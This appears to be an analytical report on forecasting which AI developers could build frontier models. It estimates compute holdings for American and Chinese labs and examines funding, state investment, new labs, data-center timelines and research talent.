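Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, most of it in its in-house chips, called TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). For Nvidia chips, Epoch starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. It then divides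 that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so a ranking of compute owners would leave out both. Epoch's estimates of how much compute five developers could use at the end of 2025 are more relevant to a forecast.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
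| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind could easily be an artifact of the method. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips sit in two well-documented sites. Even so, Epoch's documentation now gives 635,000, which partly allows for the chance that more of Colossus 2 was already running.

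The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are wide because each lab shares its parent company's chips with other businesses. Google rents many of its chips to outside customers, and both parents use large numbers of chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. The next table shows how Epoch estimates each lab's chips from its parent's total. Each figure is a median from a simulation, so the columns don't add or multiply exactly.

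| Step | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, H100e | 4.98 million | 2.31 million |
| Share installed and running | 69% | 74% |
| Share of running chips that serves the AI lab | 46% | 52% |
| Rented from other companies, H100e | none counted | 91,000 |
| Available to the lab, H100e | 1.58 million | 996,000 |

A forecaster who used the top row would overstate DeepMind's compute threefold and the Meta lab's more than twofold. The lab's share is the least well-supported number in both columns. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute served its cloud business in 2025. But that half includes compute for business customers of Google's own Gemini models. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's work accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest. Its estimate for Meta, which it calls "pretty rough", is based on little more than analysts' remarks that recommendation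 systems used 50% to 60% of the chips in mid-2025.

### The position in late 2026

Epoch has no formal estimates for the end of 2026, so the figures for this year are rougher. Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 to 6 GW each by December, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If OpenAI gets there and fills the new capacity with GB200s or their equivalent, it will have between 5.5 and 6.7 million H100e. However, converting gigawatts to H100e is getting harder because OpenAI no longer depends so heavily on Nvidia. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI agreed in November to take 457 MW of AMD chips.

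Anthropic's spending suggests that it was still well below 5 GW in the third quarter. It was paying close to $40 billion a year, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI was paying about $13 billion a year per gigawatt at the end of 2025, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. At those prices, Anthropic's spending would buy an average of 2.4 to 3.1 GW over the quarter, or roughly 2.5 to 3 million H100e. That is at least double its total at the end of 2025, but Anthropic would have to add more than 50% in a few months to reach 5 GW.

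SpaceX's two main sites had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. SpaceX had rented some of this to Anthropic, which left around 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, and a lease to Google takes another 280,000 from October. Google's supply is growing fastest in absolute terms. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e in the third quarter, more than DeepMind's estimated total nine months earlier. Some of those chips will go to cloud customers, including Anthropic, and DeepMind's share is still a guess.

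### What Chinese developers have

Epoch AI's estimates of compute use cover only American developers so far (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The most detailed count for China is in a newsletter article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up chips from four sources.

| Source | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
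| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

That is about an eighth of the world's chips and only 1.6 times what OpenAI was using. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what China's models would need for training and inference, also came to about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude. Its stated range may be too wide, because it adds up the low ends and the high ends of the four ranges. If the errors are independent, 2.2 to 4 million is closer to a true 90% range.

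Smuggling is hard to measure because most of it leaves no record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists indictments and press investigations involving nearly 300,000 H100e, then allows for undetected cases using a detection rate that could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Epoch combined the result with a second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, to get 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using that figure would raise ChinaTalk's total to about 3 million.

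The rented chips are the largest item in the count and the least certain. They include clusters in Southeast Asia that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The largest is probably ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. One reader objected that distance shouldn't prevent training, which seems right for a single large cluster. In training, the heavy traffic runs between chips in the same building, so an engineer in Beijing can supervise a run in Johor. But many small rentals in different countries would not work as one big cluster.

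The totals also overstate how useful some of the other chips are for training. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export controls. They count as only 224,000 H100e but are very good at inference. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, accounts for about 700,000 H100e, although no outside party has confirmed that its chips perform as rated. Domestic production won't close the gap soon. On generous assumptions about its output, Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

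Dividing the national total among developers takes more guesswork. If a company the size of ByteDance controlled a fifth to a third of the total, it would have 560,000 to 930,000 H100e, similar to SpaceXAI or the Meta lab. Like Meta, it would need many of them for its video feeds. The start-ups have far less. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025, enough to rent about 25,000 H100e at $2 an hour, while OpenAI was using around 900,000 for R&D by the end of that year. DeepSeek's compute is harder to estimate. Its parent, the trading firm High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That many A100s are equivalent to only about 3,000 H100e.

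For a Chinese start-up, a forecaster should start from an estimate of tens of thousands of H100e in 2025 and allow for an error of at least threefold in either direction. A start-up backed by one of the large platforms may be able to borrow many more.

### Compute outside the five leaders

The medians for the five American developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but not all were running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and the five developers had 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, 12 million were running, and their share was 51%. Epoch concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. These totals leave 6 to 10 million H100e for everyone else.

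Those remaining chips could in principle support 40 to 70 training runs the size of Grok 4's at once, since each would take about 145,000 H100e for 100 days at 40% of peak speed. In practice, most of the chips are already used for recommendations, cloud customers and smaller models, often under multi-year contracts, and many are in clusters too small for such a run.

Fewer organizations could gather enough compute in one place. Microsoft and Amazon each own millions of H100e, and CoreWeave was running about 781,000 at the end of 2025, though Microsoft and OpenAI rent much of that. Tesla reported 120,000 for training, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months. Government-backed projects outside the United States, mostly owned by local cloud companies, made up 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025.

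Start-ups can rent compute. Reflection AI, an American model developer, pays SpaceX $150 million a month for it. At the price Google pays SpaceX, that would cover about 46,000 H100e, enough to perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. This is more than twice GPT-5's estimated training compute.

This spare capacity may not last. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's running compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and pass 80% within five. An outsider could still rent a large cluster after that, but would have to outbid the two companies.

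### Common errors

Announced capacity is the easiest figure to find and the most misleading. Anthropic has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to compute under agreements that start between 2026 and 2031 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), but its compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was about 1% of that. OpenAI's planned spending rose from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In August it leased a 10 GW campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*), which is more than five times all the capacity it was running at the end of 2025. A forecaster should count only the capacity that will be running on the forecast date. Even running capacity can be lost if it is rented. For example, either side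 can end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*).

Rented chips can be counted twice, once in the owner's total and once in the tenant's. SpaceX owns the chips in Colossus 1 and Anthropic uses them, so adding the two companies' fleets together counts those chips twice. Keeping separate lists of owners and users, with each chip appearing once on each list, avoids the problem. Even specialists can count chips twice. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 Epoch found it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips a second time under "Other", which had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%.

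Even short delivery lags matter because the stock of chips grows so fast. If the stock triples every year, a delay of one quarter between sale and operation means that 24% of all chips ever sold are not yet running, and a delay of two quarters means 42%. CoreWeave took about three months to install its hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. Overheating racks delayed many of the first GB200s by months.

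An average lag can also mislead when delays are uneven. If two thirds of chips wait a year for power and the rest start at once, the average delay is eight months, which would imply that 48% of chips are running. The true share is 56%, because the chips that start at once include many from the latest and largest deliveries.

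## Judging who can raise the money in time

A list of current chip users leaves out organizations that could pay for chips next year. To find them, a forecaster needs to estimate how much each organization can raise, how long it can keep paying as costs rise, and whether the money will come early enough to get chips running before the forecast date. News of a funding round usually helps with only the first estimate.

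### Where the money comes from and what stops it

A profitable parent company is the most durable source of money. Google already owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute. In June 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year, for the use of some 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to *SpaceX signs pre-IPO deal to provide AI computing to Google* (2026). Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all have other businesses that can fund repeated attempts, as *The Warring States Period*, a July 2026 essay on the finances of the leading labs, notes. Meta's Llama models fell well behind the leaders, but Lambert ranked its new models near the top just over a year after Mark Zuckerberg redirected the company's AI work. The money stops if the main business weakens or the people in control lose interest. Loss of interest is less likely where one committed founder controls the votes,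 as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for a growing share of their compute from sales. The same essay puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $60 billion a year in mid-2026 and its compute spending at almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter. This money lasts only while customers stay and prices hold, and the essay argues that prices probably won't hold with five credible American developers competing. A government can also cut off sales. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from domestic ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that international customers got Fable back on July 1.

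Sales can't pay for a newcomer's first model, so most newcomers depend on investors, who can supply very large sums. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, equal to 23% of all private AI investment in the United States in 2025. Chinese developers have raised less. By July 2026 Z.ai had raised $4 billion by selling shares, DeepSeek more than $7 billion, and Moonshot $2 billion at a valuation of $20 billion. *The Warring States Period* (2026) concedes that its author underestimated how aggressively investors would finance challengers when he or she predicted in 2025 that the returns would go to OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of incumbents.

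Investors are willing to fund new labs partly because of the terms they get. In a typical deal, they get their money back first if the lab fails and sells itself to a larger company. This makes a lab worth backing even if its chance of success is small, so a big funding round is weaker evidence than it looks that the lab will reach the frontier. If investors lose confidence, they stop funding labs, possibly all of them at once. Woodward and Rogoyski call the labs commercially fragile for this reason, although they think a larger company would probably buy a failing lab.

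### State money

A state can outspend almost any investor, but much of its spending doesn't go toward a frontier model. The United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, by Woodward and Rogoyski's account. That averages nearly $60 billion a year, more than twice the high estimate of what entry will cost in 2028. But the total includes investments abroad and data centers that foreign companies will use. The country has agreed on a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first large cluster there, Stargate UAE. A forecaster who credited those chips to the Emirates' own Falcon models would overstate the compute available to train them.

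Foreign permission is often a tighter limit than the budget. The Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for access to chips. HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, has followed a similar path. It has more than $100 billion in planned investment and a target of 2,200 megawatts. At the same number of H100e per megawatt as OpenAI's fleet, that much power would support about two million H100e, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The capacity is still only a target, and the chips would need American approval.

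Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state except the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. They cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. But independence is a stricter standard than the six-month test. A Gulf lab that trained a competitive model on licensed American chips would pass the test, even if the US government could then stop it from training a successor.

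Governments also tend to divide their money. The European Union originally planned four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, which together would have fewer chips than the 550,000 in SpaceX's Colossus 2. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described a plan for seven sites costing about €30 billion. One site with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months. But public computing centers usually share their chips among many users, and if the consortia running these sites do the same, no developer will get two uninterrupted months.

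### What the new labs have raised

The table covers five young labs that investors have funded heavily. The sums for Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are from mid-2025, so they may be too low.

| Lab | Funding | Compute | First model | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirendil | $200 million in June 2026, $1 billion in November | Google Cloud contract of over $100 million | Mirendil-Base, October 2026 | tools for AI research |
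| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | undisclosed | none announced | AI for machine learning, science and engineering |
| Reflection AI | valuation of $25 billion | SpaceX, $6.3 billion; Nebius, over $1 billion | Beam, October 2026 | leading open-weight models |
| Safe Superintelligence | about $2 billion in a year | Google chips, amount undisclosed | none announced | superintelligence as its first product |
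| Thinking Machines | about $2 billion in a year | large Nvidia deal, March 2026 | Inkling, July 2026 | AI that people can shape and work with |

These sums are small next to the entry cost. If that cost rises to $8 billion to $26 billion a year by 2028, it will already be $2.2 billion to $3.9 billion a year in December 2026. Mirendil's two rounds combined would last three to five months, as would Discovery Loop's single round. Keeping up until mid-2028 would take $7 billion to $17 billion in total. DeepSeek's $7 billion would last 11 to 18 months.

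A lab can raise more, and its valuation gives a rough idea of how much. Mirendil raised its first $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026). After 141 days, it raised another $1 billion, at a valuation that 智东西's *狂揽80亿！前Anthropic员工押注RSI，谷歌英伟达都投了* (2026) puts at about $5 billion. Each round equaled about a fifth of the company's valuation, while Moonshot's equaled a tenth. If 10% to 20% is normal, a lab needs a valuation of $30 billion to $60 billion to raise $6 billion in one round. Mirendil's valuation grew about fivefold between its two rounds, and it would have to reach 6 to 12 times its current level to support a round that size.

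Mirendil's first model appears to contradict these figures. The company reports that one researcher, working with AI agents, pretrained a competitive coding model in three and a half months for less than $10 million in compute (Mirendil (2026)). That total includes small experiments, the final run, data processing and the agents' token costs, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas (2026)). At $2 per H100e-hour, $10 million buys at most 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The claim is therefore plausible, but it concerns a specialized model at a scale other developers had reached by early 2025.

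The Chinese outlet 字母榜, in *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), doubted that the achievement had lowered the barrier to entry much. The researcher and agents worked under strict conditions, writing their own training code and using only public data, with no synthetic data and no distillation from other models. But the comparison with rivals measured how well each model predicted code in new repositories, and Kimi K3 still came first. Mirendil is also working on much larger models, which will be better evidence of what the method costs at the frontier. It says that one with 0.5 to 2 trillion parameters is about 80% complete, and one with 2 to 10 trillion about 20%.

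Mirendil may not be aiming for the general frontier. The Next Web (2026) describes its product as a platform that other organizations could use to build models for their own problems, such as predicting a person's risk of Alzheimer's. In *Investing in Mirendil*, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026), partners at the company's lead seed investor, wrote that it makes sense for the big labs to keep developing general capabilities. The larger models could still pass the six-month test, but a forecaster should give that a lower probability than they would based on the funding alone.

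Discovery Loop is harder to judge. Jeff Dean, for many years one of Google's leading engineers, founded it with three colleagues in August 2026. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that by December the company had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on its models and infrastructure. Dean says its experiments match the scale of much larger organizations, but gives no chip count or model release date. An AI that is good at machine learning, science and engineering might well score highly on a general index, if the company releases it.

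Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a lab that could succeed technically and still fail the test. When it started in 2024, its founders planned to release nothing before superintelligence. If they keep to that plan, the lab can't pass the test before then, however good its internal models are. Thinking Machines, by contrast, was always expected to build frontier models. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) noted that, as of March 2026, the company had released only one product, Tinker, and had said little about when those models would come. The company released Inkling four months later.

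Reflection comes closest to spending at the required rate. It pays SpaceX $150 million a month and has a contract with the cloud company Nebius that runs through 2029 (The Next Web, 2026, *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*). Together these come to about $2.1 billion a year, close to the low estimate of entry cost in late 2026. Reflection's 501-billion-parameter model, Beam, was probably still outside the six-month limit. It came out in October, but in Reflection's own tests it scored about the same as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from July (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*), and Z.ai had no qualifying release between June and August. Beam also trailed the top Chinese models on a widely used test of command-line tasks (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Most of the SpaceX compute had been available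 for only a few months, though, so Reflection's next model will be a better test of what the money bought.

Contracts and funding rounds shouldn't be added together. Mirendil will pay for its Google Cloud contract out of the $1.2 billion it has raised, some of which came from Google. Alphabet also invested in Discovery Loop, and Nvidia invested in Mirendil and Reflection. When a supplier is also an investor, part of the money goes back to it, and a supplier that runs into trouble can cut off both funding and chips.

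### What a billion dollars buys

How much a lab must raise depends mainly on how soon it needs the chips. According to a reader's comment on *The Warring States Period*, Blackwell chips on a long contract usually cost $12 billion a year for one gigawatt, or about 400,000 chips, which works out to $30,000 per chip per year. Google is paying SpaceX about $100,000 per chip per year. The table counts each chip as 2.53 H100e and assumes that a training run the size of Grok 4's needs 145,000 H100e for 100 days.

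| $1 billion spent on | Chips for one year | H100e for one year | Months of a Grok 4-sized cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long contract at the usual price | 33,000 | 84,000 | 7 |
| Quick access at the price Google pays | 10,000 | 25,000 | 2 |

A billion dollars pays for two runs the size of Grok 4's at the usual price, and less than one at Google's price. But if staff costs take a quarter of the budget and the final run gets 10% to 23% of the compute, that run would have one to three times GPT-5's compute at the usual price, and less than GPT-5's at Google's price.

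The usual price is a problem for a young company, because a five-year contract for those 33,000 chips would cost $5 billion in total. Exit clauses make larger contracts possible. Quartz (2026) reported that, after the first three months, either side can end Reflection's agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. Reflection had therefore firmly committed to about six months of payments, or $900 million at most, rather than the full $6.3 billion.

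Buying gives a lab more security than renting, but fewer chips at first. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a lab can build 26 megawatts for a billion dollars, enough for about 10,000 Blackwell chips. It can use the chips for years, but has to wait for the data center to be built.

### From money to running chips

Some observers argue that the time it takes to build a data center shuts out late starters. A one-gigawatt site finished in 2026 cost about $45 billion including chips and took one to two years to build. Even a state with an unlimited budget would have to wait that long. If a newcomer found a better way to train models, the established developers would copy it while the newcomer was still building, and run it on more chips. Individual developers' sites are also heading toward five gigawatts, at about $200 billion each, so each year fewer organizations could catch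 up.

Several steps cause the delay. A developer has to find a site with enough electricity, and new grid connections and power plants can take years. It then has to build the facility and install cooling. Chips may arrive in batches over several months, and engineers need time to install them and fix faults. Some of this work can overlap, but a shortage of power delays every later step, however much money is available.

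Renting skips most of these steps because someone else has already done them. Mirendil announced its seed round on June 24, 2026, and was running on Google's TPUs by August 6 (Mowry, 2026, *Mirendil taps AI Hypercomputer TPUs and GPUs for pre- and post-training applications*). Reflection got immediate access to SpaceX's chips (Axios, 2026, *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*). Google's much larger order began with a ramp-up period of about four months, with full payments starting in October.

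These examples show that not every late starter has to wait one to two years. Google's rented chips amount to about 280,000 H100e, nearly twice what a run the size of Grok 4's needs. But they use only about a quarter of a gigawatt, so anyone trying to match the leaders' total compute would still have to wait that long. Passing the six-month test takes much less compute, as Moonshot showed.

Renting also depends on someone having chips to spare. According to *The Warring States Period*, SpaceX had them partly because earlier versions of Grok had stopped being competitive. With Grok improving again, SpaceX may want them back, and another cluster of that size may not be available to rent when a new lab needs one.

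The forecast date sets a deadline for raising the money. Suppose the final run takes 100 days, and post-training and testing take another three months. The chips then have to be running at least six months before release. For a release by the end of 2027, a lab that rents chips and already has a working training method needs its money by about March 2027. A first-time developer should allow longer, since Thinking Machines took about a year from its big funding round to Inkling. A developer that builds its own site would have needed the money between mid-2025 and mid-2026. A state that starts building in December 2026 could therefore release a model in mid-2028 at the earliest, unless it also rents chips.

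## Weighing talent

A lab that gets its chips running on time still needs people who can make a very large training run succeed. Methods that work in small runs can fail in large ones, chips break down partway through, and a mistake in the data may go unnoticed for weeks. DeepSeek reported that it never had to roll V3's training back to an earlier point, which suggests a skilled team. Outsiders learn such things only after a model exists, so before then a forecaster has to judge a team by its size, its members' past work, their pay, and who joins and leaves.

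### Headcount

Headcount is the easiest of these to find and one of the least useful. Late in 2023, Anthropic had 300 employees and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, had 275, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Only Anthropic went on to lead the field. Funding was a much better clue, since Anthropic had more than $7 billion and Cohere had $435 million.

Total headcount has become even less informative as the labs have grown into large businesses. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, categorized the jobs that the leading labs were advertising in March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Openings show whom a company wants to hire, not who works there, and one posting can lead to ten hires or none. Comparisons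 with Google are harder still because, as Epoch AI points out, OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff.

### DeepSeek's authors

Author lists show who did the technical work, and DeepSeek has published more of them than most frontier developers. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, to look up the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 (55%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some American affiliation, most of them for only a year.

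The two researchers' June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two papers, bringing the total to 356 authors. The share with wholly Chinese careers barely changed, at 53.5%. The 31 people who co-wrote all five original papers also co-wrote both new ones. With that core in place, DeepSeek went from a 67-billion-parameter model in January 2024 to a 671-billion-parameter one that December. A stable group training ever larger models was a public sign of competence that a forecaster looking only for veterans of American labs would have missed.

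Citation counts are less useful. DeepSeek's median author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 authors listed on the safety document for OpenAI's o1. Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's central contributors were better established, but they rely partly on comparing the 31 most consistent people at DeepSeek with everyone on OpenAI's list. By 2026, DeepSeek's median had risen to 681, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's papers. Citations therefore tend to rise after a lab has succeeded, which is too late for a forecast.

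Author lists also include people who did no research. Of the 197 names on the V3 paper, 30 worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance. Some of the careers in the study probably belong to other people with the same names. OpenAlex lists 15 of DeepSeek's authors as holding American posts in 2025, including one at a children's hospital in Boston, and the earlier affiliations it lists include Pfizer and a fuel-cell company. If these are mix-ups, DeepSeek's team is even more homegrown than the study found, and the study's citation counts for the team are too high.

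### Who stays and who leaves

The newest data on moves between labs come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. The table combines Zeki's figures, reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), with older retention rates from the investment firm SignalFire, published by Fortune (2025).

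| Lab | Annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | Hires per departure | Retention of staff hired in the two years to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

The number of hires per departure looks like a measure of loyalty, but it depends heavily on growth. If a lab's staff grows by a fraction *g* in a year and a fraction *q* of the original staff leaves, then

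$$\frac{\text{hires}}{\text{departures}} = \frac{g+q}{q} = 1 + \frac{g}{q}$$

Given the growth rates in the table, Anthropic was losing about 7% of its staff a year and OpenAI about 21%. Anthropic keeps people better, but if it had grown only as fast as DeepMind, its ratio would have been about 5 instead of 22. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years.

Zeki also reports that specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers but only 15.6% of its joiners, and it counts this as a net loss. But at two joiners for every leaver, DeepMind would still gain about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Google's models were still near the top in October, so the departures had not yet done obvious damage.

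Zeki leaves out managers and executives, who may include the people who lead training runs. A forecaster should track those people by name. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI in June 2026. Old author lists are a poor guide to who still works at a lab. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 paper lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have left.

Pay helps explain which organizations can attract staff. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. This gap is better evidence of the labs' budgets than of the quality of their staff, since DeepSeek built competitive models while paying the lower salaries. The comparison also covers only junior staff, while labs compete hardest for a few senior people whose pay is mostly private and often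 in shares.

Few researchers move from the United States to China, but those few can matter a lot. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked in the United States and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot. China's research base has grown mainly because more people stay there. Chinese institutions' share of the sampled NeurIPS authors rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Counts based on conference papers underrepresent labs that have stopped publishing, which include most of the leaders.

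### How know-how travels

Published papers mostly describe what worked. A researcher from a leading lab also knows what failed, which results from small experiments held up at full scale, and which problems are worth the compute. Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, even if their contracts stop them from taking code and documents. It is valuable because labs spend far more compute on research than on final training runs, and a recruit who already knows how an experiment turns out saves the new employer the cost of running it.

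Hiring has become a more important way for knowledge to spread between labs as they publish less. Nolan notes that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, but someone who resigns can start at a rival much sooner unless a noncompete clause prevents it. About 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

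Knowledge of training methods soon goes out of date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates that reaching a given score took 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024. Someone who left a leading lab in early 2023 and learned nothing new would have been using very inefficient methods by late 2024.

Leaders also learn from smaller rivals by hiring their staff. Fortune (2026) reported that two co-founders of Thinking Machines and another member of its founding team returned to OpenAI in January 2026, taking with them whatever the start-up had learned. A follower probably gains more from each recruit because it has more to learn, but a leader can afford more recruits. Epoch AI doubts that the movement of staff between labs favors smaller ones enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

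### Can a good team make up for less compute?

Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* argued in 2025 that compute was becoming abundant and that the next advances would depend on exceptional people. It cited Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek as labs built on that idea. Compute has since become more expensive to rent, but the rest of the argument is stronger, because good researchers choose better experiments, get answers from smaller ones and find methods that need less compute.

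The opposing view is that compute both attracts researchers and makes them more productive. People who want to test ideas at scale join the labs that have the chips to do it, and those labs can also pay more. Epoch AI notes that the transformer (the design behind today's language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can replace compute. They modeled research effort *F* as a combination of research compute *K* and researchers *L*:

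$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ sets the weight of compute, and σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. The estimate of σ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The data cover 2014 to 2024 but include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

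The first version of the model gave a σ of about 2.6. At that value, if compute and researchers start out equally important, a lab with a tenth of its rival's research compute could keep up by employing 2.5 times as many researchers. The second version replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which falls as models get larger. It gave a σ indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

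Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this assumption holds the number of experiments constant, which could badly distort the second estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls their findings inconclusive and proposes that labs give teams random amounts of staff and compute. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

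Mertens and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer. Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, whereas differences between developers mattered much more among smaller models. But the top model in their data was GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training. GPT-5 soon did better with less compute, so compute's share has probably fallen.

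The developer effects are also a poor measure of talent. DeepSeek, the usual example of a team that beat richer rivals, was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, while Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text generated by bigger models, so its score probably reflects its training data more than its people. Even within one company, some models were over 40 times as efficient as others. A team's rating therefore only loosely predicts how good its next model will be.

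Talent deserves more weight in the six-month test than in a forecast of who will lead. A skilled team can plausibly make up for having a few times less compute than the leaders, especially if it can learn from them, and that may be enough to follow them closely.

### Labs founded by people who left

Anthropic is the best example of former employees overtaking the company they left. Its founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. They included Dario Amodei, who had run research there, and several people who had worked on GPT-3 and the scaling laws behind it. The team also stayed together. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that all seven co-founders will share control of 50.1% of the ordinary votes once the company goes public.

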